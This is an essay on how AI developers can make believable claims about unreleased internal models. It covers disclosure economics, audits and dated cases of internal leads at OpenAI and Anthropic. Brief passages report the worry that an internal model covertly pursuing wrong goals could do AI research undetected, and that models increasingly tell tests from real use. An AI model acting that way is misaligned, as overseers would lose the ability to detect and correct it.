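# How AI developers can show outsiders what their unreleased models can do

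## What is hidden inside an AI company, and who needs to know?

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is a program that gets its abilities mostly from training on data, with few handwritten rules. Frontier developers are the small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that train models at or near the highest level of capability of the day. They use their newest models in-house before customers can, and they never release some models at all. An internal model is one that a developer has, and may already be using, but has not made available to the public.

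Outsiders usually learn about internal models late, if they learn about them at all. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the public a rare look at theirs. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a chart of the company's training progress that included one model nobody outside the company could use. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with a similar chart in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), picked out three unreleased models on Anthropic's chart, from August, September and November, the last of them well ahead of the strongest model Anthropic had released. Anthropic may also have had unreleased models that the chart left out.

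### From training to release

Work on a model starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text and code from the tokens before it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). 机器之心 reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish put most of the Claude models released in 2026 below 10^26 FLOP.

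Pretraining loss measures how good the predictions are. For a text of N tokens that the model did not see in training, it is the average

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, e^L, so a model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Developers use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and Kaplan notes that they rarely share it. An outsider can therefore normally see neither the training run nor the number that describes it. Even with the numbers in hand, comparing two companies is hard, because, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out, different training data and different ways of cutting text into tokens give different scores.

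Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Kaplan lists solving science problems and writing code among the things models learn at this stage, and pretraining loss doesn't measure any of this. According to Anthropic's figures, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5 on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says improvements increasingly come from work after the initial training, so even an outsider who knew a model's loss would miss a good part of what it can do.

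The developer then tests the model, and often has been testing it all along. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. "Evaluation" is a broader term, which Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, uses for the whole process of measuring performance, including the test conditions and grading. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes elaborate simulations in which novices work through a sequence of steps like those of a biological attack, with and without a model, to measure how much the model helps. Some developers have published safety frameworks that link such results to decisions about developing or releasing a model.

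Outsiders see only the parts of this that the developer publishes or that an invited evaluator may pass on. For example, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluation group, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

A company can start using a model internally while still developing it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argued that this stage needs attention of its own. They define internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Staff may work with versions that lack the safeguards customers get, including "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. An internal model may also have access that no customer's chatbot has to the company's code, its computing clusters and perhaps the software that trains its successor.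 Stix and colleagues worry most that a model covertly pursuing the wrong goals could do the company's AI research undetected, or that a company could accumulate great economic or political power before anyone outside notices.

Stix and colleagues also explain why a company might keep its best model to itself. AI researchers are the scarcest labour in the industry, and a model that does their work could be worth more to the company if used only internally than if sold, because rivals could use it too once it was on sale. They acknowledged in April 2025 that much of this was conjecture. The public evidence then consisted of a few cases, such as the six months GPT-4 spent inside OpenAI before release. Later evidence has supported their argument. A year later, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cited Anthropic's own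 statement that its Mythos Preview model was in wide internal use late in its development, and a fourfold average gain in productivity among staff who used it.

Outsiders can learn about a released AI system from user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors. Kwon and Casper (2026) observe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that when a system is used only internally, information reaches outsiders only if the company chooses to disclose it. Internal systems also change more continuously than products do. Customers want stable versions, but staff can retrain an internal system, connect it to others or split it into variants at any time.

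Charnock and colleagues reject the definition of internal deployment that Stix and colleagues use. They count any model as internally deployed if it does privileged tasks inside the developer, meaning tasks that materially shape the developer's research, development or infrastructure. These tasks include generating training data and doing safety research. The model counts even if the public can also use it, so a publicly sold chatbot that writes the company's training code is internally deployed under their definition but not under Stix and colleagues'.

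A reporting duty that covered only models that nobody outside the developer can use would lapse on the day of release, even if the model kept all its permissions inside the company. That is a good reason to prefer the wider definition for rules about what a model might do in-house. Exclusivity is what matters if the concern is what a company is keeping out of sight. Charnock and colleagues accept that models only the developer can use, which they would call "unreleased models", pose a separate problem because their capabilities are especially hard to assess.

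### Why a model has no single capability level

Even if an outsider obtained a test score for an internal model, the score would describe the model in only one set-up. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompting, tools, extra training or more computing time. The amount of elicitation can change the score a good deal. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives separate low-elicitation and high-elicitation forecasts for the same benchmarks in software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. The forecasts differ in how much work goes into the prompts, the tools and the scaffold, which is the software around a model that lets it act in steps.

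More computing time can make a model more capable, even when nothing else changes. A model might solve a certain problem on only 1% of its attempts. Given 500 independent attempts and a reliable way to recognise a correct answer, it has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.99^500) of solving the problem. Longer reasoning on a single attempt can also help. Charnock and colleagues note that extra computing when a model is used can raise its effective capabilities far beyond what its training compute would suggest.

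A developer with many chips can thus get more out of a model than a customer who pays by the query. Safeguards also often reduce capability, as Stix and colleagues point out, and the internal version may not have them. So a company can hold back capability even when it has released all its models.

### Who would act on the information

A government would use information about a company's unreleased models to decide whether to test a model itself, restrict it, or prepare defences, for instance against a sudden improvement in models' hacking ability. Regulators currently cannot reliably find out for themselves which internal systems a company has. Kwon and Casper describe the problem as circular, because regulators need this information to oversee companies but could compel companies to disclose it only if oversight already existed.

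Voters must also decide whether to support rules or a slowdown. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives this as a reason for publishing three measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

What rival developers know about each other can affect how fast they go. Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and to stay below each one until they are better able to understand and monitor their models. A company is more likely to keep to such a limit if it can see that the others do. But Charnock and colleagues warn that if a developer reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal research, competitors may feel compelled to speed up their own research. Pachocki published his chart even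 though he acknowledged that it showed competitors where OpenAI stood.

Investors want to know what a company is worth. Sales are a poor guide to that if the company's best model is not for sale. Stix and colleagues suggest that selling access to a model could eventually bring in much less than the value of using it in-house.

Other states would have to decide whether to sign an agreement on AI, and later whether to believe that everyone was complying. Many proposals rely on monitoring large computing clusters. In *backslashN's Shortform*, forum user backslashN (2026) worried that if frontier models need as little computing power as McCandlish's figure of 10^26 FLOP, clusters too small to monitor could soon be enough to train dangerous models. A reply in the same thread pointed out that the figure covers most Claude models of 2026, so the strongest may have used more. This uncertainty makes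 it harder for a state to choose a threshold.

### Four kinds of claim

These audiences need statements from a developer that they can rely on, and some statements are far easier to support than others. Let s(m, e) be the score that model m reaches under elicitation method e, and let c be a stated level of capability.

A developer makes a lower-bound claim when it says it has at least a given capability, meaning that s(m, e) ≥ c for some model m and some method e. An example is "We have a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software." One real success is enough to prove it. Charnock and colleagues recount that Anthropic made this kind of claim about Mythos while the model was still unreleased, publishing detailed benchmark results and reporting a large jump in hacking ability.

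**Upper-bound claims.** The developer says that none of its models exceeds a stated level of capability, for example, "No model of ours could guide a novice through making a biological weapon." For this to be true, s(m, e) must stay below c for every model the company has and every method anyone might try, but testers can try only some of those methods. Stix and colleagues caution that failing to find a capability may not be evidence that the model lacks it. Benchmarks also stop being informative once the best models score near the top. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes a low score harder to trust. In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models might meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

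Written arguments can also fall short. METR (2026) reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on automated AI research and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was a survey of model use, which had problems with sample size and framing. The conclusion may still be true, but the section did not give outsiders good grounds for accepting it.

A **completeness claim** is a claim that every relevant model, training run or computer is on a list, such as "These are the only five models we trained this year above 10^25 FLOP." *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a system that would depend on such a claim, in which each company would keep a database accounting for all the computing power it uses, workload by workload. If even one cluster were missing, the claim would be false, and the database might not reveal the omission. An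 upper-bound claim about a whole company has the same weakness, because nobody can test a model they don't know about.

Even an honest developer may struggle to list its internal models. Charnock and colleagues expect that drawing up and reconciling this inventory would be one of the main initial costs of reporting. When staff continually retrain and copy models, someone also has to decide when a variant counts as a new model.

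**Claims about pace** concern how fast a developer is moving. AP (2026) reported in November 2026 that, according to an outside analysis, Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Such claims depend heavily on the measure used. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss, expressed as the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to 2025 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, some seven times faster. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, hardly differ on this measure. Yet Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmark scores, finds that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, while pretraining loss was still falling slowly. Both findings can be right, since the acceleration Epoch AI found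 roughly coincides with the growing use of reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not capture.

The analysis behind the AP story was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's evaluators had far more access than the public gets, and they could share their broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

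## What makes a claim about an unreleased model believable?

Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, so readers had to decide how far to trust a conclusion they could not check. Economists have studied similar problems since the 1970s, involving job applicants, salesmen and company managers. Like AI developers, these people know things that others need to know, and may gain by misleading them.

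### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play down

A developer has several reasons to make its unreleased models sound stronger than they are. Investors will pay more for a share of a company they think is ahead. Researchers like to work with the best models. A large customer may be more willing to sign a long contract if it expects a much better product next year, and officials are more likely to consult a company on policy if they believe it is about to build something important.

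But a developer also has reasons to make its models sound weaker. News of a dangerous capability could frighten the public, bring new regulation, or lead a government to delay the release. It could also push rivals to speed up, as Charnock and colleagues fear, or show them which lines of research are working.

One company can have all these motives at once, because different audiences read the same announcement. When Anthropic reported a large jump in Mythos's hacking ability, the news could worry a regulator and impress an investor. So an outsider can't discount every claim a little, as if developers always exaggerated. A statement deserves more weight if it goes against the speaker's interest, and whether it does depends on the audience. A company that tells investors its new model has fallen behind a rival's is probably being honest. The same admission to a regulator is much weaker evidence,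 because the company may benefit from seeming less capable.

### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a message "cheap talk" when sending it takes no money or effort and the listener can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows some number and a receiver who hears the message and then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, when neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour alone, the sender in effect reports only a range in which the number lies.

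A small example shows why. Suppose a model's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Investors want to estimate it correctly. The company would like them to overestimate it by 0.1, which is enough to help it raise money but not so much that the product later disappoints. If investors believed exact figures, a company at 0.5 would report 0.6, so investors can't believe exact figures. They can believe a vaguer report. Let the company say only "low" or "high", with a dividing line at t. Investors who hear "low" will estimate t/2, and those who hear "high" will estimate (1 + t)/2. A company exactly on the line would like an estimate of t + 0.1. It must have no preference between the two words, so t + 0.1 has to be halfway between the two estimates:

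t + 0.1 = (1 + 2t)/4, which gives t = 0.3.

Companies below 0.3 then do best by saying "low", and companies above 0.3 by saying "high", so investors learn a little. If the company wanted an overestimate of 0.25 or more, no dividing line would work, and investors would learn nothing from what it said.

Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, talk can be more informative the closer the two sides' preferences are. A developer's private warning to a government agency could therefore be very informative if both want to prevent the same accident. A denial carries very little information if the company wants the regulator's estimate of its model's abilities to be as low as possible whatever the truth is, because every company with that aim will issue the same denial.

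### Signals that cost some senders more than others

If words aren't enough, a company can back its claim with an action that would be too expensive for a company in a different position. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) analyzes this kind of signal using education. In its example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2, and the employer can't tell them apart. An amount y of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays a wage of 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and a wage of 1 to everyone else.

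A less productive worker ends up with 2 − y* after studying and 1 without studying, so won't study if the education requirement, y*, is above 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − y*/2 after studying and also 1 without, so will study as long as y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly, even though education makes nobody more productive in this example.

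A worker's signal to an employer works because sending it takes more money or effort for less productive workers. If it took the same for everyone, Spence notes, everyone would invest in it equally and the employer would learn nothing from it. By the same reasoning, a lavish launch event is weak evidence that a model is good if a company with a mediocre model could afford one too.

This kind of signal works well for lower-bound claims. A company whose model can prove hard new theorems can easily publish a few, while a company without such a model would have to hire mathematicians and pass off their work as the model's, and might still fail.

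Upper-bound claims are hard to make believable because a company can easily make a strong model look weak. It can submit an older model for testing, or it can give the newer one less computing time or train it to fail certain tasks. A company with something to hide can therefore produce a poor result as easily as one with nothing to hide.

Reputation can also deter lying. Spence chose to study job applicants partly because they are in the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. The big AI developers make public claims often, so they have a reputation to lose. But lying will damage it only if someone finds out. A company that exaggerates what a forthcoming model can do will be exposed when customers try it, but one that falsely denies having a strong model might never be caught if it keeps the model in-house.

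### Why silence can count as bad news

If a fact can be checked, a company may gain nothing by keeping quiet about it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and can't lie, but may say as little as he likes. If he says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because if there were seven he could have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. Knowing this, the seller does best to state the true number. Economists call this result "unravelling".

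Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but can't misreport it. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman discloses everything relevant. If the result held for AI, governments would hardly need reporting laws, because they could assume the worst about any developer that kept quiet, and developers with good news would hurry to prove it.

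The result applies only to claims that someone can check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which is easy to verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. A developer's statement that "our models are well within safe limits" is similarly vague. A score on a named test is easier to verify, provided the developer states the model version and test conditions.

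Grossman also considers what happens when quality is too hard to verify. Buyers can't easily judge how well a car is built, but they can see whether it breaks down. A warranty against breakdowns costs the maker of bad cars more than the maker of good ones, so buyers will suspect a seller who offers only partial cover. A developer could offer something similar by agreeing to pay a large penalty if anyone later finds that it had a much stronger model than it declared. An honest company would expect to pay nothing. Suppose hiding the model is worth $1 billion to a dishonest company. To make hiding unprofitable, the penalty must exceed $5 billion if the chance of being caught is 20%, or $1.25 billion if the chance is 80%.

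### Why developers can stay silent anyway

Several things stop the unravelling in practice, one being that disclosure may give away secrets. According to Richarson (2001), Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) showed that the higher the fixed cost of disclosure, the better a firm's news must be before the firm will share it.

Suppose outsiders value a company at anything from 0 to 100 after seeing its evidence, with every value equally likely, and a company loses 20 by disclosing because rivals learn from the evidence. A company valued at 40 is then left with 20 if it discloses. If all the companies below 40 stay silent, outsiders will value a silent company at their average, which is also 20. Companies above 40 therefore gain by disclosing, and the two-fifths below 40 stay silent. If the loss rises to 50, no company gains by disclosing. With such losses, outsiders can no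 longer assume the worst about a silent company, because some silent companies have fairly good news but would lose more than they gained by sharing it.

Disclosing information that could help rivals is a serious concern for AI developers, and Anthropic cited it when it redacted METR's evidence. Because a company with nothing embarrassing to hide could give the same reason, a dishonest company can use it as a believable excuse.

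The need to protect secrets doesn't fully explain why managers withhold information, though. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why they also withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. One answer is that investors may not know whether a manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

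Suppose that three companies in four have evidence about their models, again with values spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that disclosure is free. The remaining quarter have no evidence, perhaps because they haven't run the tests, and can't prove that they have none. In equilibrium, companies whose evidence puts them below about 33 stay silent. Out of 100 companies, 25 are then silent because they have no evidence, and these are worth 50 on average. Another 25 are silent because their evidence is bad, and these are worth about 17 on average. Outsiders can't tell the two groups apart, so they value every silent company at the overall average of about 33, and a company worth 20 gains by staying silent.

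Outsiders often don't know whether a company has finished training a new model, let alone whether it has tested the model for a particular danger. Milgrom recognised this difficulty in his own theory. His result assumes that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". For an AI developer, that would be a claim of completeness, which is the hardest kind to support. Full disclosure therefore follows from the theory only if there is already a way to find out what the developer has to disclose.

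Dye's later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, assumes that investors sometimes learn whether a firm has received information. The more likely they are to learn this, the more the firm discloses. A government could use the same effect by requiring developers to report that they had finished a large training run, even if they didn't have to say how capable the resulting model was. Silence about the model's abilities would then look more suspicious.

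Outsiders can also read only a limited amount of data. Milgrom analysed a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable items. The buyer allows for this by assuming that the rest are no better than the worst item shown. If a company publishes ten of its 50 test results, a reader should therefore assume that the other 40 are no better than the weakest of the ten, but can do so only if they know the other 40 exist.

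Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) point out that a manager deciding whether to disclose one piece of news must also consider that more may arrive later. A developer that continually trains models faces this choice all year. If it announces a capability in March and says nothing in June, people will draw conclusions from its silence.

Finally, unlike the apple seller, who had only buyers to think about, an AI company has audiences that differ on what counts as bad news. An investor who hears nothing about a company's next model may suspect that it is disappointing, while a regulator may suspect that it is dangerous. Neither can be sure which the company is hiding, and evidence that reassures one may worry the other.

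### What a denial or an audit is worth

Probability theory gives a way to measure how much a statement or a test should change an outsider's mind. Let H mean that a company is hiding a model much stronger than any it has declared, and let E be a piece of evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not H) P(not H)].

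P(H) is the probability, before seeing the evidence E, that a company has a hidden model, and P(H | E) is the probability after seeing it. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely it would be from a company that has a hidden model than from one that doesn't.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a company is hiding a model. Out of 100 such companies, 30 would be hiding one. If all 100 deny it, the denials don't help the outsider distinguish those 30 from the other 70, so the probability stays at 30%.

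Suppose an auditor checks 100 companies, 30 of which have hidden models. The audit detects a hidden model 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm, so it catches 24 of the 30 companies and misses 6. The other 70 companies all pass. Of the 76 companies with a clean result, 6 have hidden models, so a clean result lowers the probability that a company has one from 30% to 6/76, or about 8%.

An audit may be much less useful if the company chooses what the auditor sees. If the chance of detection falls to 20%, the auditor catches only 6 of the 30 companies with an undeclared model, and the other 24 pass along with the 70 honest companies. The probability that a company that passes has an undeclared model is then 24/94, or about 26%, which is hardly better than after a bare denial. Both audits could end with the same published statement that the auditor found no sign of an undeclared model.

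| What the outsider learns | Hidden models that would pass, out of 30 | Honest companies that would pass, out of 70 | Probability of a hidden model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company denies it | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Clean audit with 80% detection | 6 | 70 | about 8% |
| Clean audit with 20% detection | 24 | 70 | about 26% |

Outsiders may not know which kind of audit took place. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues report in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers usually grant access to non-public information under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence an assessment's scope, timing and publication. If an outsider thinks the strong and the weak audit are equally likely, the average chance of detection is 50%, and a clean result lowers the probability only to about 18%. Publishing the terms of access would therefore help a company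 that had allowed a thorough audit.

A second audit helps only if it could catch what the first one missed. Two independent audits, each with an 80% chance of detection, would bring the probability below 2%. But if both auditors relied on the same list of computing clusters, and the company had left a cluster off, the second audit might add nothing.

An outsider can also learn from a refusal. Suppose half of the companies with hidden models refuse to be audited, but only a tenth of the honest ones do. That makes 15 refusals from companies with hidden models and 7 from honest companies, so a refusal raises the probability that a company has a hidden model to about 68%. If half of the honest companies also refused, to protect their trade secrets, a refusal would leave the probability at 30%. An audit that keeps legitimate secrets safe therefore encourages honest companies to accept and makes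 a refusal more suspicious.

These numbers depend on the detection rate, which nobody has measured for hidden AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels for how much confidence an audit can give. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company gives them. Only the highest level would let them rule out significant deception, and according to the paper, neither of the top two is feasible yet.

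### Four questions for any proposed mechanism

The economic theory covers claims in general. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) asked which claims AI developers in particular could support, and with what tools. Many companies had adopted ethical principles by then, but these weren't binding, and outsiders could seldom tell whether a company was following them. The report contrasts this with air travel, where passengers rely on technologies, laws and institutions rather than the manufacturer's publicity about safety.

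"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood of being true people can assess with evidence and arguments. This standard is looser than formal verification in computer science, which seeks a mathematical proof. It suits claims about unreleased models because a clean audit that lowers a suspicion from 30% to 8% is useful even though it proves nothing. "We have trained no model with more than 10^26 FLOP" meets the standard, but "We develop AI responsibly" doesn't, because nobody can say what would show it to be false.

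Brundage, Avin and colleagues divide the available tools into three groups. Institutional tools, such as outside audits, affect people's incentives and make their behaviour easier to see. Software tools include audit trails, which record how a system was developed and used. Hardware tools include secure chips and precise measurement of computing power. The report was mainly about whether AI systems are safe, secure, fair and respectful of privacy, rather than hidden capability, but it also observes that a developer may lack the means to make a verifiable claim even if it wants to. This applies directly to hidden models, since an honest company that has none may be unable to prove it.

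Together with the economics, this suggests four questions to ask of any way for a developer to support a claim about its unreleased models.

1. Would a company with something to hide find it harder to send this signal? If it could do so just as easily, as with a denial, the signal should change nobody's mind. Cost alone isn't enough, because the cost has to fall more heavily on the company that is misleading people.

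2. Who can check it? A mathematical proof is open to anyone with the skill or the software to check it. Running a very large model takes computing power that few outsiders have, which is one reason the 2020 report wanted governments to fund more of it for universities. When only an invited auditor can see the evidence, everyone else has to trust the auditor, and needs to know who chose and paid for them and what they were allowed to see.

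3. What does a lie cost? *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier theory into models where people can withhold information but can't lie, and models of cheap talk. AI developers are usually somewhere in between, since they can lie but may pay for it through fines, lawsuits or lost trust. The expected cost is roughly the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught, so a severe law with no means of detection may deter very little.

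4. Which kind of claim does it support? A published theorem can support a lower-bound claim, but it can't show that the company has nothing stronger or that it has declared every model.

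## How far have internal models run ahead of public ones?

The audit examples started from a 30% estimated chance that a company was hiding a much stronger model. A real outsider would base that estimate partly on how far ahead internal models have turned out to be in the past. There are at least three ways to measure that lead, so there is no single figure for it.

One way to measure the lag is to count from the end of a model's training to its release. This covers the whole time the company has the finished model to itself, although developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before release. Another is to count from first internal use to announcement, which shows how long staff worked with the model before outsiders knew about it. This period can be much shorter than the time the company has the model to itself, since the public may have to wait months after the announcement to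 use it.

The remaining method compares scores. Subtract the best public model's score from the best internal model's, and divide by the speed of progress:

lead in months = 12 × (internal score − public score) / (points gained per year).

This gives an answer even for a model the company never releases. But it needs a score from inside the company, and the result depends heavily on the assumed speed.

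### Cases with dates

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. It presented test results for o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on 20 December 2024, and Epoch AI dates the public release to 16 April 2025. OpenAI therefore had o3 for at least 117 days before releasing it.

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Acharya and Delaney, in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, an essay for the think tank IAPS, pointed out that OpenAI launched GPT-5 a few weeks later without releasing the olympiad model. They expected the public to wait months for it.

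Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview by late February 2026, at least six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. The announcement didn't make the model publicly available. The first comparable model that anyone could sign up for was Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June (Willison, 2026). The lead was 15 weeks if measured to that release rather than to the announcement.

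In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report, current as of 15 July, that disclosed two more internal models, known only as Model 1 and Model 2. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 1 was about as capable as Mythos Preview and its successor Mythos 5, and Anthropic didn't expect to use it widely even in-house. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic meant to keep it for internal use.

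Anthropic's charts of 4 December include three unreleased models. 机器之心 gives their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's benchmark index, as 175.8 for the August model, 181.8 for the September model and 186.3 for the November model. Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on general release, scored 179.4.

| Model | Start point | End point | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of training, August 2022 | Public release, 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
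| o3 | Announcement, 20 December 2024 | Public release, 16 April 2025 | Just under 4 months |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | Announcement, 19 July 2025 | Still unreleased in early August 2025 | Unfinished; Acharya and Delaney expected months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use, by late February 2026 | Announcement, 7 April 2026 | At least 6 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use, by late February 2026 | Release of the comparable Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | At least 15 weeks |
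| Anthropic's Model 2 | In existence by 15 July 2026 | No release planned | None |
| Anthropic's August model | August 2026, on the chart | Release of the higher-scoring Fable 5.2, 9 November 2026 | 14 weeks or less |
| Anthropic's September model | September 2026, on the chart | No released Claude model had matched it by 4 December 2026 | At least 9 weeks |
| Anthropic's November model | November 2026, on the chart | No released Claude model had matched it by 4 December 2026 | Unfinished |

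The last three start dates are less certain than the others. 机器之心 puts Fable 5.1 in August and Fable 5.2 in September, but Anthropic's launch pages, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), give September and 9 November. The news report may be wrong, or the dates on the chart may mark an earlier stage, such as the end of training, in which case Fable 5.2 took between six and ten weeks to reach the public.

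The chart also seems to leave out at least one model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, scored 169.9. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 1.5 points higher, which would put it at about 171.4, well below the August model's 175.8. If Anthropic used the same scale in both documents, Model 2 isn't any of the three models on the chart.

The chart may also omit a stronger model that Anthropic is still training, or has trained but not yet deployed. 机器之心 reports that, according to Kaplan's caption, the internal model with the lowest loss is the strongest one Anthropic has deployed internally.

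### Turning points into months

Anthropic fitted a line to the scores of its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and found a gain of about 13.6 AECI points a year. Epoch AI reports a similar gain of 14 points a year on its own index for the best public models from all companies since September 2024. At 13.6 points a year, an internal model 5 points ahead of the best public one has a lead of about 4.4 months.

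Progress at Anthropic now appears to be faster than that. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI is making the company's AI research and development about 1.9 times as fast, and potentially up to 3 times. If scores also rise 1.9 times as fast, the same 5 points would take about 2.3 months.

That condition may not hold, because faster research does not necessarily raise benchmark scores in proportion. METR also cautions that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. The released Claude models offer a rough check. Fable 5 scored 169.9 in June and Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 in November, a gain of 9.5 points in five months. That is equivalent to 22.8 points a year, about 1.7 times the older trend.

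The November model is 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2, and the length of that lead in months varies threefold with the assumed speed.

| Assumed speed | Points a year | A 5-point lead | The November model's 6.9-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trend up to February 2026 | 13.6 | 4.4 months | 6.1 months |
| Released Claude models, June to November 2026 | 22.8 | 2.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 1.9 times the older trend | 25.8 | 2.3 months | 3.2 months |
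| 3 times the older trend | 40.8 | 1.5 months | 2.0 months |

Which row to use depends on the purpose. Predicting when the public will have a model as good as the November one requires knowing the speed of future public releases, which nobody knows. The chart does show when Anthropic reached today's public level, because Anthropic's August model scored below Fable 5.2 and its September model scored above it. If the chart's dates are right, customers in early December were using a level of capability that Anthropic had passed internally two to three months before.

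OpenAI's figures are even more sensitive to the choice of speed. 机器之心 gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's unreleased November model as 0.732, against 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, its best public model. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham left the unreleased model out when they calculated how fast OpenAI's loss was falling. The difference of 0.029 amounts to almost 16 months of progress at their speed for 2022 to 2025, 0.022 a year, but little more than two months at their speed after February 2026, 0.156 a year. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning, so neither estimate measures how much more the new model can do.

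When progress speeds up, the gap between internal and public models can grow in capability while staying the same in months. At 13.6 points a year, a company whose internal models are always three months ahead of its public ones has a lead of 3.4 points. When progress is 1.9 times as fast, that lead is about 6.5 points, even though the company's release habits haven't changed.

Mythos Preview shows how converting a lead in points into months can mislead. By Anthropic's measurements, it stood about 5.8 points above the older trend line, while Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days later, stood about 1.0 point above it. After adjusting for the line's slight rise over those nine days, Mythos Preview was ahead by about 4.5 points, or four months of progress at the older rate. But the public got Fable 5, a model of the same class, less than two months after Opus 4.7. The wait was shorter because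 Anthropic already had a model of that class and only needed to decide that its safeguards were good enough.

A single index can also hide a lead in one skill. Model 2 was 1.5 AECI points ahead of Mythos 5, which Mowshowitz counts as about a month of progress. But he reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. He guesses that Anthropic didn't bother to give Model 2 a full set of general skills, given its purpose. If so, the AECI understates Model 2's lead in the kind of work Anthropic wanted it to do.

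### From past gaps to present ones

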